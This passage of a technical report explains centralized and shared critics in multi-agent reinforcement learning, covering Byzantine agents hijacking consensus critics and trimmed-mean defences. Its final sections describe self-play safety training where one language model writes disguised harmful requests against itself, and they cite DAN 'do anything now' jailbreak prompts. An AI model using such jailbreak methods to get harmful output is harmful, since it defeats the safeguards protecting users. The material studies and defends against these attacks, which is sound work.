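| Coin | Guess | Informed critic's value | Update | Local critic's value | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | +1 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads | Tails | −1 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
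| Tails | Heads | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Tails | +1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Both critics give an average update of 0. The variance is 0.25 with the informed critic and 0 with the local one.

Whenever the coin shows heads, the informed critic's updates make the guesser more likely to say heads, whatever it said in that game. This doesn't help it guess the next coin, which is flipped anew. If heads comes up in 60 of 100 games, the average update is +0.1 and the guesser will say heads a little more often, which makes no difference against a fair coin. The drift matters only if the opponent can choose which side to hide. A guesser that says heads 60% of the time would lose an average of 0.2 a game to an opponent who always hides tails.

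The informed critic's values in this game are also identical to the rewards. A guesser with no critic, learning only from wins and losses, would receive the same updates, so the informed critic leaks no more about the coin than plain trial and error does.

### The averaging argument

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proves that this holds in general for teams. Each agent $i$ chooses its action $a_i$ from its own history $h_i$, which is what it has observed and done so far. A local critic $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ has the same information as the agent, while a joint critic $Q(h, a)$ takes in every agent's history and action. Both predict the same return, and if both have converged to the true values, the average policy update is the same with either.

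The argument has three steps:

1. The local value is the average of the joint values over everything the agent cannot see: $Q_i(h_i,a_i) = \mathbb{E}[\,Q(h,a) \mid h_i, a_i\,]$.
2. The other factor in the update, the slope of $\log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, depends only on the agent's own history and action. It stays constant while the hidden information varies.
3. Averaging the joint critic's updates over the hidden information therefore gives the average joint value times that constant, which is the local critic's update.

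Their other main theorem concerns the noise. For a policy with one parameter, the joint critic's updates have a variance that exceeds the local critic's by

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big(Q(h,a)\mid h_i,a_i\big)\,\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The difference is never negative. In the coin game, the joint value has a variance of 1 for any given guess and the squared slope is 0.25, so the difference is 0.25, as in the table.

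In the museum, however, letting the thief's critic see the guard's room reduced the variance from 0.31 to 0.25. The thief there used the critic as a baseline, subtracting its estimate from the actual return. The return varies with the guard's random choice, and a baseline that takes the guard's room into account removes some of that variation. If the critic's action value replaces the return, as in Lyu and colleagues' theorem, a local critic has already averaged over the guard's choices. For the coin-tossing thief, the variance is then 0.25 with the local critic and 0.56 with the informed one.

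### Does the argument need a common reward?

Lyu and colleagues assume that all the agents receive the same reward, but their proof does not depend on this. Let $U_i$ be agent $i$'s own return, and let its joint critic predict $U_i$ from all the agents' histories and actions. The first step still holds because, for any $U_i$, averaging the prediction over the hidden information gives the prediction without that information. The second step concerns only agent $i$'s policy, and the third combines the first two. The formula for the extra variance follows in the same way. No other agent's reward appears in the proof, so it makes no difference whether the others want $U_i$ to be high or low.

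The extension to rivals is an inference from the proof, and the paper's experiments are all cooperative. One of its examples is close to the rival case because it rewards each agent individually. Two agents each see a random bit and guess the other's, and each receives $r$ for a match and $-r$ for a mismatch. The local critic's value is always 0, while the joint critic's value has a variance of $r^2$.

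A common reward does let one critic train every agent, and it helps learning converge. A team that follows these updates approaches a local optimum, which is also a Nash equilibrium. Rivals with the same average updates may cycle through strategies without settling.

The argument also requires that the update be proportional to the critic's value. If the guesser can decline to guess and take 0.3 for certain, it should, because guessing is worth 0 on average. But suppose the program learns only from values above zero. With an informed critic, guessing then gets credit for +1 half the time and for nothing otherwise, an average of 0.5, so the guesser learns to guess even though it can't see the coin. A local critic would avoid this by valuing guessing at 0. Filters of this kind are common. Liao and colleagues, for example, trained only on negotiation dialogues with above-average scores.

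### What happened in experiments

The most direct test for a leak is the Guess Game, in which two teammates each see a random bit and try to name the other's. They earn 10 if both are right, 0 if only one is, and −10 if neither is. If both choose a third action instead, they earn 5. A single controller that saw both bits could earn 10 every time, but agents that see only their own bit can average at most 5, so a higher average would indicate a leak.

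Lyu and colleagues did not find this. Agents with local critics reliably settled on 5, and agents with a joint critic did so less reliably, even though that critic could distinguish every combination of bits and guesses. Raising the stakes to +100 and −100 made the joint critic's instability worse, and averaging over larger batches reduced it, as expected if the problem is noise.

In the Climb Game, two agents each pick one of three actions, with no hidden information. They earn 11 if both pick the first and 5 if both pick the third, but lose 30 if one picks the first and the other the second. Against a partner who plays randomly, the first action averages −6.3 for both agents, while the third averages 3.7 for one and 1.7 for the other. A joint critic soon learns that 11 is available, but in 50 runs per method, agents with either type of critic ended up with 5, while a single controller always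 found the 11. The critic's estimates for good combinations do not reach the policies, because each policy responds only to the average payoffs of its own actions.

The extra noise did hurt performance in a few tasks. In Dec-Tiger, two agents face two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Listening earns −2 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. The agents earn 20 if both open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door, and −100 if they open different doors. With a joint critic, they learned to open the same door without listening first, which earns −15 on average. Agents with local critics did better. In a task where two agents must catch a moving target together, the joint critic also did worse than local critics as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12.

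In most of the other tasks, including small battles in the video game StarCraft II, joint and local critics performed about equally well. The theorems assume perfect critics, but a local critic is harder to train because its target varies with information it doesn't receive. A joint critic is easier to train but makes the policy's learning noisier, and which effect is larger depends on the task.

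### Critics that see only the state

Many centralized critics take in the true state of the game but not what each player has observed. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can bias the policy's updates, making them wrong even on average.

In the coin game, for example, suppose the guesser can give up 0.5 of its reward to look under the cup before guessing. Looking guarantees a win, so it is worth 0.5 overall, while a blind guess is worth 0. At first the guesser looks in half the games and always guesses correctly after looking. In the other half, it guesses at random.

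Say the coin shows heads. A critic that sees only the coin gets the same input before and after the look. In a third of these situations, the guesser pays 0.5 and the critic's input stays the same. Half of them end in a correct guess and a sixth in a wrong one. If the critic bootstraps, its value $V$ for this state has to satisfy

$$V = \tfrac13(-0.5 + V) + \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac16(-1)$$

which gives $V = 0.25$. Looking then seems to be worth −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, less than a blind guess, so the guesser learns to stop looking. The opponent's secret is quite safe here. The guesser suffers, because its critic cannot tell a player who knows the coin from one who doesn't.

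Dec-Tiger has the same problem. For one simple pair of policies, Lyu and colleagues calculate that a state-only critic assigns a value of −18.175 to another round of listening, wherever the tiger is and whatever the agents have heard. If both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, they will open the right-hand door next, which is worth 19.93 on average.

Giving the critic both the state and the players' histories removes the bias. In the coin game, this critic's input shows whether the guesser has looked, so it assigns a value of 1 to the position after a look and the correct value of 0.5 to the act of looking. In theory, its updates are at least as noisy as those of a critic with only the joint history. Lyu and colleagues still recommend it as the default because it is easier to train, and in a version of predator-prey with limited vision it clearly beat critics that used only the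 state or only the history.

State-only critics did best in most of the StarCraft battles that Lyu and colleagues tested. Units there see everything nearby, and what lies further away rarely affects the right move. For the same reason, they expect little bias in MADDPG's original test games. The bias even helped in one task, where two agents could push a box to a near target for a reward of 10 or to a far one for 100. Only the agents with the state-only critic learned to go for the far target.

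### Secrets that last longer than one update

Each round of the hidden-coin game has a new coin, but a policy can learn a secret that stays the same across games. If an opponent hides heads 60% of the time, guessing heads is worth 0.2 on average, and the guesser learns to say heads at the same average rate with either critic. Similarly, if a rival used one encryption key throughout training and again in play, the other side's policy could have adapted to it. This doesn't require sharing the critic's inputs, because a policy can learn the pattern from the rewards alone.

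An informed critic can itself leak private information if the policy is updated while the secret is still hidden and still affects play. Suppose the coin stays under the cup for two guesses, and the players learn the results only after the second. The program updates the guesser between the two guesses, with a step size of 1. If the coin shows heads, the informed critic's update moves $\theta$ to 0.5, which raises the guesser's probability of saying heads from 50% to 62%. If it shows tails, the guesser shifts towards tails by the same amount. The second guess now wins about 0.24 on average, whereas a local critic would have left the guesser at 50%.

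A shared critic can't leak private information during play if training ends before play begins. The risk is greater for a pricing program that keeps learning while it sells, because a rival's costs may stay the same for months.

An implementation can also leak private information if the policy and critic share network layers and the opponent's observations enter those layers, because the policy then receives them too. The averaging argument covers only policies that receive just their own side's information. Under that condition, it also applies when language models train against each other and a critic reads one side's hidden reasoning.

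### Using an informed evaluation to choose moves

So far the critic has only trained the policy. A program that uses an evaluation of the full state to choose moves during play can cheat, as a coin guesser would by picking whichever guess the informed critic values at +1. Boney, Ilin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play Imperfect-Information Games by Imitating an Oracle Planner*, built a planner that sees the full state for two video games, including Clash Royale, in which players don't see each other's cards. They note that the planner itself could serve as a cheating opponent. To get a fair player, they trained a second network to predict the planner's moves from what one player can see.

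The second network doesn't see hidden information, but it may copy moves that make sense only for a player who sees everything. In the coin game with the option of taking 0.3, the planner always guesses, because it always wins. A network that imitated it would also guess, and would earn 0 on average instead of the 0.3 it could have taken. Unlike an informed critic's values, which average out to the right value for an uninformed player, an informed planner's actions don't average out to the right action. Boney and colleagues report that imitation worked well after a few hundred battles. In Clash Royale, players reveal their cards by playing them, which may limit how often the planner's extra knowledge changes the best move.

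Programs for card games such as bridge and Skat often use a related shortcut called *determinization*. As *Mixture of Public and Private Distributions in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) describes it, the program samples many possible arrangements of the hidden information, evaluates each with a method for games in which everything is visible, and picks the move with the best average result.

Suppose the guesser must first choose between taking 0.3 and playing on. Playing on wins in every sample, because the guess always matches the coin shown in that sample. The average is +1, so the program plays on. It then has to guess without seeing the coin and earns 0 on average.

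This error is called *strategy fusion*. *Combining Prediction of Human Decisions with ISMCTS in Imperfect Information Games* (2017) traces it to the assumption that a player can act differently in situations it cannot tell apart. The error distorts the values of earlier decisions, but at the guess itself, the program would correctly value both options at 0.

An informed critic in training avoids this because it predicts the results of the policy that is actually playing. If that policy guesses at random, the critic values playing on at 0, whichever side the coin shows. Determinization instead evaluates how well a player who could see the coin would do. The same distinction matters for training targets. *Efficiently Training Neural Networks for Imperfect Information Games by Sampling Information Sets* (2024) trains networks on the average of full-information evaluations over the positions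 a player considers possible. In the coin game, this target would be +1 for playing on.

*Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) reduces the error by waiting longer before treating the hidden information as visible. If the program waits until after the guess, it gives playing on a value of 0 and takes the 0.3 instead. The method improved play the most in games where strategy fusion has a large effect.

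### Values that depend on beliefs

Sampling has a further problem when the opponent also has to reason about what the player is hiding. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) gives an example from a small version of Battleships in which, after some shots, each player's remaining ship can be in only two places. A player knows where its own ship is, so it considers only two of the four combinations possible. If the search starts from just those two, the player's ship is in the same place in both, and the search treats its position as known to the opponent. It then predicts that the opponent will sink the ship within two turns, before the player can win, so all moves look equally hopeless. Starting the search from all four combinations fixes this.

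Even then, the search needs the probability of each combination. If the player assigns a slightly higher probability to one hiding place, it will always shoot there first, and the opponent can exploit this by always hiding in the other. Programs for such games therefore often allow for the possibility that the opponent has been playing a different strategy.

Schmid (2021) explains in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that the value of a position is a single number in chess, but in poker it depends on how likely each player is to hold each hand. A value function for poker therefore takes in these probabilities and returns one value for every hand that each player might hold.

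Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the difference. Suppose the first player has secretly chosen, and the second player knows only how often the first makes each choice:

| First player's mix of rock, paper, scissors | Second player's best reply | Value to the first player of having rock, paper, scissors | Value to the second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 60% | Rock | 0, +1, −1 | 0.4 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | Paper | −1, 0, +1 | 0.1 |
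| One third each | Any | Depends on the reply | 0 |

"The first player has rock" therefore has no value of its own. A small change in the probabilities can also change the value of having rock by a large amount. If the first player plays 34% rock, 33% paper and 33% scissors, the best reply is paper, and having rock is worth −1 to the first player. With 33% rock, 34% paper and 33% scissors, the best reply is scissors, and having rock is worth +1. The value to the second player is 0.01 in both cases.

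A critic in ordinary training doesn't need these probabilities as an input, because it estimates returns under the current policies, which already determine how often the first player chooses rock. A search tries other policies, which change the probabilities, so its value function needs them as an input. DeepStack combined search with this kind of value function and became the first program to beat professional players at no-limit Texas hold'em.

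### Learning one opponent's habits

A critic that relies on the current policies can lead to the overfitting that worried Lowe and colleagues. The guesser who learned to say heads against an opponent who plays heads 60% of the time wins an average of 0.2 a game until the opponent switches to tails, and then loses every game. The guesser could have learned this habit from results alone, so the critic hasn't leaked private information, but the policy is still easy to exploit.

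Constant adaptation doesn't solve this, because players who always give the best reply to each other's latest policy can cycle forever, like the thief and the guard. Averaging their policies over the cycle doesn't reliably help either. In a small zero-sum game that Schmid analyses, each player's best policy is to choose the first of two actions two thirds of the time, but over a cycle each chooses it only half the time. Against an opponent who knew this, one player would lose 0.5 a game and the other 1.

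Kubíček and colleagues address this by training an additional critic to predict results against several altered versions of the opponent's policy. A search that used the critic's estimates played Battleships and the card game Goofspiel better than the policy network alone. In two games small enough to measure exploitability, the search was no easier to exploit than the network.

AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, is the best-known program to combine an informed baseline with varied opponents. Players of this game cannot see most of what the opponent is building. DeepMind (2019) says AlphaStar's training used a "centralised value baseline", which took in both players' observations. The policy received only its own side's observations, so it had to send out scouts. Because the extra information went into a baseline, it could reduce the noise in the updates without changing their average.

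AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, which was enough to beat the built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. It then trained with a method similar to the actor-critic methods described earlier. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, this stage maximized its win rate against a mixture of opponents, so any one opponent's habits mattered less.

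## Can one party take over a jointly maintained critic?

In the designs described so far, the training program could read every agent's rewards. Some groups want a common value estimate without giving anybody that access. For example, several power companies might want to know how well they are doing as a group without revealing what each earns. They can keep separate critics and repeatedly average the critics' parameters, which is the "running average" arrangement from the start of the report.

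Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, introduced the best-known algorithm of this kind, a *consensus actor-critic* method. Every agent sees the state and everyone's actions but only its own reward. The agents exchange messages with their neighbours in a network, and their common goal is to maximize the average of all their returns. With discounted returns, each round has two steps:

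$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha\,\big(r_i + \gamma V(s'; v_i) - V(s; v_i)\big)\,\nabla V(s; v_i)$$

$$v_i \leftarrow \sum_j c_{ij}\,\tilde v_j$$

$v_i$ stands for the parameters of agent $i$'s critic. In the first step, each agent does an ordinary critic update using only its own reward. In the second step, it replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours', where $c_{ij}$ is the weight agent $i$ gives to agent $j$.

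The weights that an agent gives out must add up to one, and the weights it receives must add up to one on average over time. The second condition gives every agent the same influence on the result.

To improve its policy, an agent also needs to know how good an action was for the team, which it can't determine from its own reward alone. The agents therefore use the same two steps to learn a second function, $\bar r$, which estimates the team's average reward for each state and combination of actions. Each agent then uses $\bar r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$ as the advantage in its policy update.

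Zhang and colleagues prove that this works for linear critics, whose estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. If the policies stay fixed, all the critics converge to the same approximation of the team-average value, as if every agent could see all the rewards.

In a simple example, three agents receive rewards of 1, 3 and −10 in every round and care only about the next reward, so each critic is a single number. All three critics start at 0, the step size is 0.1, and each agent gives all three critics a weight of one third when averaging. After the first local step, the critics are 0.1, 0.3 and −1, and averaging moves them all to −0.2. After the next round they are at −0.38, and they eventually converge to −2, the average of the three rewards.

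### An agent that stops listening

*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) showed that a single agent can take over the whole network. The attacker keeps sending out its critic but skips the averaging step, so it learns only from its own reward. This result counts against the claim by Zhang and colleagues that robustness against malicious attacks is an advantage of working without a central controller.

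Suppose the third agent in the example does this, moving its critic to −10 and keeping it there. The other two agents keep averaging their critics with it. At a constant step size of 0.1, their critics settle at −8. In each round, their own rewards raise them to −7.1 and −6.9, and averaging these with −10 brings them back to −8. With a step size of 0.01, they settle at about −9.8. The convergence theorems assume that the step size shrinks towards zero, which lets the noise average out. The honest agents' rewards then have less and less effect, while the effect of averaging stays the same, so all three critics end at −10. Giving the third agent a smaller weight would slow the takeover but not prevent it.

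The general theorem concerns the equation that the critics' final parameters $v$ satisfy:

$$\Phi^\top D\,(R + \gamma P\,\Phi v - \Phi v) = 0$$

Each row of $\Phi$ lists the features of one state, so $\Phi v$ contains the critic's estimates. $D$ gives how often each state occurs, $P$ the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and $R$ the expected reward in each state. The bracket contains the average prediction error for each state, and at the solution these errors cause no net change in any parameter. In honest training, $R$ is the average of all agents' rewards. If agent $j$ ignores what the other agents send, $R$ becomes agent $j$'s reward alone.

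The proof first shows that all the parameters stay bounded. The attacker learns as a single agent would, so its critic converges to its own values. The other agents keep averaging, so the differences between all the critics vanish and the other critics converge to the attacker's values too.

The attacker takes over the estimate of the team's reward in the same way, and the other agents' policies then serve its interests. Suppose the first agent chooses between two actions. X brings the three agents the rewards above, and Y brings them −6, −6 and 0. The team averages are −2 for X and −4 for Y, so under honest averaging the first agent learns to choose X. After the takeover, the estimates are −10 for X and 0 for Y. The first agent switches to Y, and its own reward falls by 7 a round. The algorithm uses that reward only in the local critic step, which the averaging overrides.

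The theorem assumes linear critics with the same features for all agents, a network that is connected on average, and exactly one attacker with a fixed objective. This objective can be anything, because the attacker may invent the reward it trains on. The outcome changes if the second agent in the example also ignores the other agents' values. It then keeps its own value of 3, and the first agent ends up at −3.5, halfway between 3 and −10.

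Figura and colleagues also simulated the attack with neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. Five agents moved around a 6 × 6 grid, and each lost reward for its distance from its own target and for collisions. After 200 episodes of honest training, all five reached their targets. When one agent stopped averaging, only that agent reached its target. Its reward did not depend on whether the others reached theirs, so a critic that represented only its reward did not train them to do so.

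Zhang and colleagues designed the algorithm for agents who want to maximize the team's average. If the agents were self-interested, the third agent in the example would have a reason to deviate, because it gains 10 a round by not listening. It could also keep listening but exaggerate its loss from X. If it trained its critic as though its reward for X were −17, the average for X would fall to about −4.3, below the −4 for Y, and the first agent would again choose Y.

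### Discarding extreme values

The usual defence is a *trimmed mean*. Each agent sorts the values it receives, discards the $H$ highest and the $H$ lowest, and averages the rest. Suppose four honest agents have estimates of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an attacker sends −10. The plain average of all five values is 0. With $H = 1$, trimming removes −10 and 4 and leaves an average of 2, fairly close to the honest average of 2.5.

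Trimming also discards honest values, as it did with the 4. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) explains why the result is still reasonable. If an attacker's value survives, it lies between honest values that the agent discarded, so it is no more extreme than they are. "Byzantine" is the standard term for participants who may send anything, including different messages to different neighbours.

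*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a weakness that arises when critics have several parameters. In its example, three honest agents estimate the team's reward in two states using a straight line with two parameters, an intercept and a slope. The honest rewards in the first state are 1, 2 and 3. An attacker keeps sending an intercept of 5 and a slope of −10. Although the agents trim each parameter separately, their estimate for the first state rises above 3, the highest honest reward.

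Their solution is to trim prediction errors instead of parameters. Agent $i$ converts each neighbour's message into a single number:

$$\epsilon_{ij} = \frac{\phi(s)^\top(\tilde v_j - v_i)}{\alpha\,\lVert\phi(s)\rVert^2}$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the list of features of the current state. This estimates how far agent $j$'s reward and next estimate differed from its prediction. Agent $i$ discards up to $H$ numbers above its own error and up to $H$ below it, averages the rest, and updates its critic with the result. However many parameters an attacker sends, it can influence only this one number, and trimming keeps the average within the range of the honest agents' numbers.

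The guarantee holds only if there are at most $H$ attackers and the network is well connected, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent that receives messages from at least $2H + 1$ agents outside its group. With one attacker, this takes at least five agents even if every agent can message every other, so the three-agent example is too small. The proof also assumes that the attackers' policies eventually stop changing.

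Figura and colleagues tested the method with neural networks on a similar grid task with five agents, averaging over five runs of 10,000 episodes:

| What one agent does | Team without trimming | Team with $H = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Near-optimal | Near-optimal |
| Ignores the others' critics | Serves that agent's objective | Maximizes the team's average |
| Sends constant values | Performs poorly | Withstands the attack |
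| Trains the shared estimates on the opposite of the team's rewards | Learns to lower its own returns | Near-optimal |

Trimming worked against all three attacks and barely reduced performance when every agent cooperated. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one small task with a single attacker. *An Algorithm for Adversary Aware Decentralized Networked MARL* (Sarkar, 2023) proposes a trimming rule for several attackers, with a cap on how many can be neighbours of any one agent, but gives no convergence proof or experiments.

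The formula for $\epsilon_{ij}$ can also let an agent work out a neighbour's reward, even though the agents never send their rewards directly. Figura and colleagues prove that once the critics agree, the formula gives the neighbour's exact prediction error. An agent can then add its own prediction to this error to recover the neighbour's reward. In the first example, all three critics stood at −0.2 after one round, and the second agent then sent 0.12. The first agent can work out that the second agent's critic moved by 0.32, which at a step size of 0.1 means an error of 3.2. Adding the prediction of −0.2 gives the second agent's reward, 3.

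### Honest agents who look like attackers

Suppose the agent that sent −10 is honest and really does lose 10 each round because of the team's behaviour. The true average of the five rewards is then 0, but trimming still gives 2. The other agents would treat the team's behaviour as a success and ignore the serious harm to that agent.

Figura and colleagues' guarantee reflects this problem. Their trimming method brings the critics only to within some distance of the honest average. This distance grows with the differences between the honest agents' rewards and is zero if those rewards are identical, so trimming works best when the honest agents have similar rewards.

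Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks*, prove that no other algorithm can avoid the problem entirely. If even one attacker is possible, no algorithm can guarantee that the honest agents learn their equal-weight average. To see why, take four agents with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and consider two cases:

- The first agent is an attacker, but it follows the algorithm perfectly, as an honest agent with a reward of 1 would. The correct answer is the average of 2, 3 and 4, which is 3.
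- The fourth agent is an attacker and behaves in the same way. The correct answer is the average of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2.

The second and third agents receive the same messages in both cases, so they must reach the same answer in both, and that answer will be wrong in at least one case.

Hairi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee every honest agent a positive weight, even if the weights may be unequal. With $h$ honest agents and up to $f$ attackers, at most $h - f$ of the honest agents can be guaranteed one. Suppose there is at most one attacker and the rewards are 1, 2, 2 and 4. If the fourth agent is the attacker, any weighted average of the honest rewards lies between 1 and 2. If the first is the attacker, it lies between 2 and 4. The middle agents again cannot tell which case they are in, so the only safe answer is 2. But if the fourth agent is the attacker, an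 answer of 2 gives the honest first agent a weight of zero. In the earlier weighted-sum analysis, this means the critic leaves out that agent's interests.

These results hold even if all the agents can communicate directly and the attackers lie only in their messages. Hairi and colleagues also propose a trimming algorithm and prove that the honest agents come to agree when the critics have one parameter, though the value they agree on may keep changing. In a test with ten agents, two of them malicious, the algorithm performed best overall among several defences. The agents were rewarded largely for how well the group covered a set of landmarks, so the test gives little evidence about honest agents with conflicting interests.

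Agents can fully recover from an attack if they are all honest and only their messages can be altered. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026), agents also forward their neighbours' messages, and a recipient accepts a message only if enough identical copies arrive. Suppose an attacker can alter one transmission per round, and two agents have three separate routes between them. At least two correct copies then arrive, and the attacker can forge only one, so the recipient can require two matching copies. Lee and Panagou prove that with linear critics and a suitable network, the agents converge to exactly the same result as without an attack. The method doesn't help against an agent that lies about its own critic, because all the copies of its message will match.

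Opponents can avoid these problems by leaving each other's critic parameters out of the average. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) presents a method in which agents average their critics' parameters. Its version for games with adversaries uses the sign flip described earlier, so in a zero-sum game a team can predict its opponent's best moves from its own critic, without the opponent's parameters.

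## What happens when one network plays both attacker and defender?

Opponents with separate critics need not share any parameters, but some recent safety training for language models uses the same network for both opponents. The model writes a request meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, then switches roles and answers the request itself. The game is zero-sum, and training in either role updates the same weights.

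Vadori and colleagues showed that the usual update for a shared policy improves each role against a fixed opponent, so the two roles keep separate objectives even though they share weights. But each update applies the sum of both roles' changes to the same weights, and a change that helps one role may hurt the other.

### Self-RedTeam

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe a system of this kind called Self-RedTeam. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. One round goes as follows:

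1. The program draws a seed request from a dataset. Half the seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files. The other half only sound similar, such as a request for a program that reads public government files.
2. The model, in the attacker's role, rewrites the seed. It tries to disguise a harmful request while keeping its aim, or to make a harmless request look suspicious.
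3. The same model, in the defender's role, sees only the rewritten request and answers it.
4. A separate classifier, WildGuard, decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

In both roles, the model first writes out its reasoning, which is hidden from the opponent and the classifier. The harmless seeds keep the defender from winning by refusing everything.

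The defender gains reward for a harmless answer and loses reward for a harmful one. It also gains for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the same two amounts with the signs reversed. On top of this, each role gains or loses reward depending on whether it follows the required format, and the attacker does so depending on whether it preserves the seed's intent. If every part counts one point, a harmful seed can lead to these totals:

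| Outcome | Defender | Attacker | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defender refuses | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The defender gives a harmful answer | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| The defender refuses, but the attacker broke the format | 3 | −2 | 1 |

As long as both roles follow the rules, their rewards add up to a constant, so one side's gain is the other's loss. An attacker that breaks the format loses two points that the defender does not receive, so the complete reward is not zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat extra terms like this penalty as constraints on the players, and their proof that the defender is safe at a Nash equilibrium covers only the zero-sum part of the reward.

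Self-RedTeam has no learned critic. For each token (a word or piece of a word) at position $t$ in a text by role $P$, the program computes

$$A_{P,t} = R_P - \beta\sum_{i=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}$$

$R_P$ is the role's reward for the round. The sum measures how far the model has moved from its starting version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, over the rest of the text, and $\beta = 0.01$ sets the size of the penalty. The program then subtracts the average of these numbers for the same role and divides by their standard deviation, so the attacker's texts are never compared with the defender's.

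### What the training achieved

Liu and colleagues trained several models with 3 to 14 billion parameters for about 200 steps, which took two to four hours on four GPUs. They mixed in ordinary conversations generated by the original model to preserve general quality. The table gives results before and after training for four models that already had standard safety training. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests, and DAN contains prompts that tell the model it can "do anything now".

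| Model | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, DAN | Harmless requests answered | Chat quality (win rate against GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 51.7% → 33.0% | 87.2% → 89.0% | 21.1% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 94.8% → 96.0% | 33.4% → 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 21.7% → 10.6% | 95.6% → 96.3% | 36.9% → 38.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 54.0% → 23.9% | 92.4% → 94.9% | 24.7% → 21.4% |

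The models gave far fewer harmful answers without refusing more of the harmless requests in this test, though more than a third of the disguised requests still worked on the Qwen models. The training seeds also came from WildJailbreak, so the DAN results are better evidence that the defence carries over to other attacks. The gains do not seem to depend on WildGuard's particular errors. With a different judge, an attack that keeps refining its prompt succeeded against the 14B model 10.8% of the time after training, down from 21.8%.

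To test whether the changing attacker mattered, Liu and colleagues also trained a 14B defender on a fixed set of attacks. This defender, trained with the ordinary conversations mixed in, gave harmful answers to 50.5% of the WildJailbreak requests, compared with 37.2% after self-play. The two were about equal on DAN. Self-play without the ordinary conversations reduced harmful answers on WildJailbreak further, to 27.2%, but the model's chat quality fell to 21.0%.

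An attacker benefits from a changing opponent too. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. After self-play, no tactic made up more than 30%.

All of this supports training against an opponent that keeps adapting. It doesn't show that the opponent should share the defender's weights, because the main experiments don't include two separate networks trained against each other.

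AlphaZero and the negotiation experiments by Liao and colleagues also use one set of weights for both sides. OpenAI has used self-play between an attacker and a defender at a much larger scale to train GPT-Red, an attacker that then helped train GPT-5.6. *Reflections and Fragments*, a paper on multi-turn attacks discussed below, mentions this but doesn't say whether GPT-Red shared weights with its opponent.

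### Why each role needs its own baseline

Suppose the defender has become good and only one attack in 20 succeeds. Leave out the extra rewards, so that each side gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The attacker then earns −0.9 on average, and its texts receive the following credit:

| | Successful attack | Failed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Raw return | +1 | −1 |
| Minus the attacker's average | +1.9 | −0.1 |
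| Also divided by the standard deviation (0.44) | +4.4 | −0.2 |

With raw returns, 19 in 20 updates make the attacker's text less likely, including any sensible reasoning in it, and the same share make the defender's text more likely. These effects cancel on average, but in a finite batch they are mostly noise. Subtracting the attacker's average return reduces its mean squared credit from 1 to 0.19 and concentrates that credit on the rare successful attack.

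A single baseline for both roles would not help here. The attacker averages −0.9 and the defender +0.9, so their combined average is 0 and subtracting it changes nothing. Liu and colleagues report that normalizing by role was critical for letting one model learn from opposite rewards, but they do not remove this step in any of their main comparisons.

### SPIRAL

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly by training language models on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a small version of poker), and a negotiation over resources. One network plays both sides, and an instruction specifies which side it is on. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1 at the end of the game.

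Their method, role-conditioned advantage estimation, keeps a running average of the returns for each game $G$ and role $p$:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow 0.95\,b_{G,p} + 0.05\,R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

Suppose the player who moves first wins 70% of the games and there are no draws. The first player's average return is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the second player's is −0.4. Without a baseline, the mean squared return is 1. Subtracting each role's average return reduces this by 16%, to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If the first player then loses a game, its running average falls from 0.4 to 0.33, and the text it wrote gets an advantage of −1 − 0.33 = −1.33.

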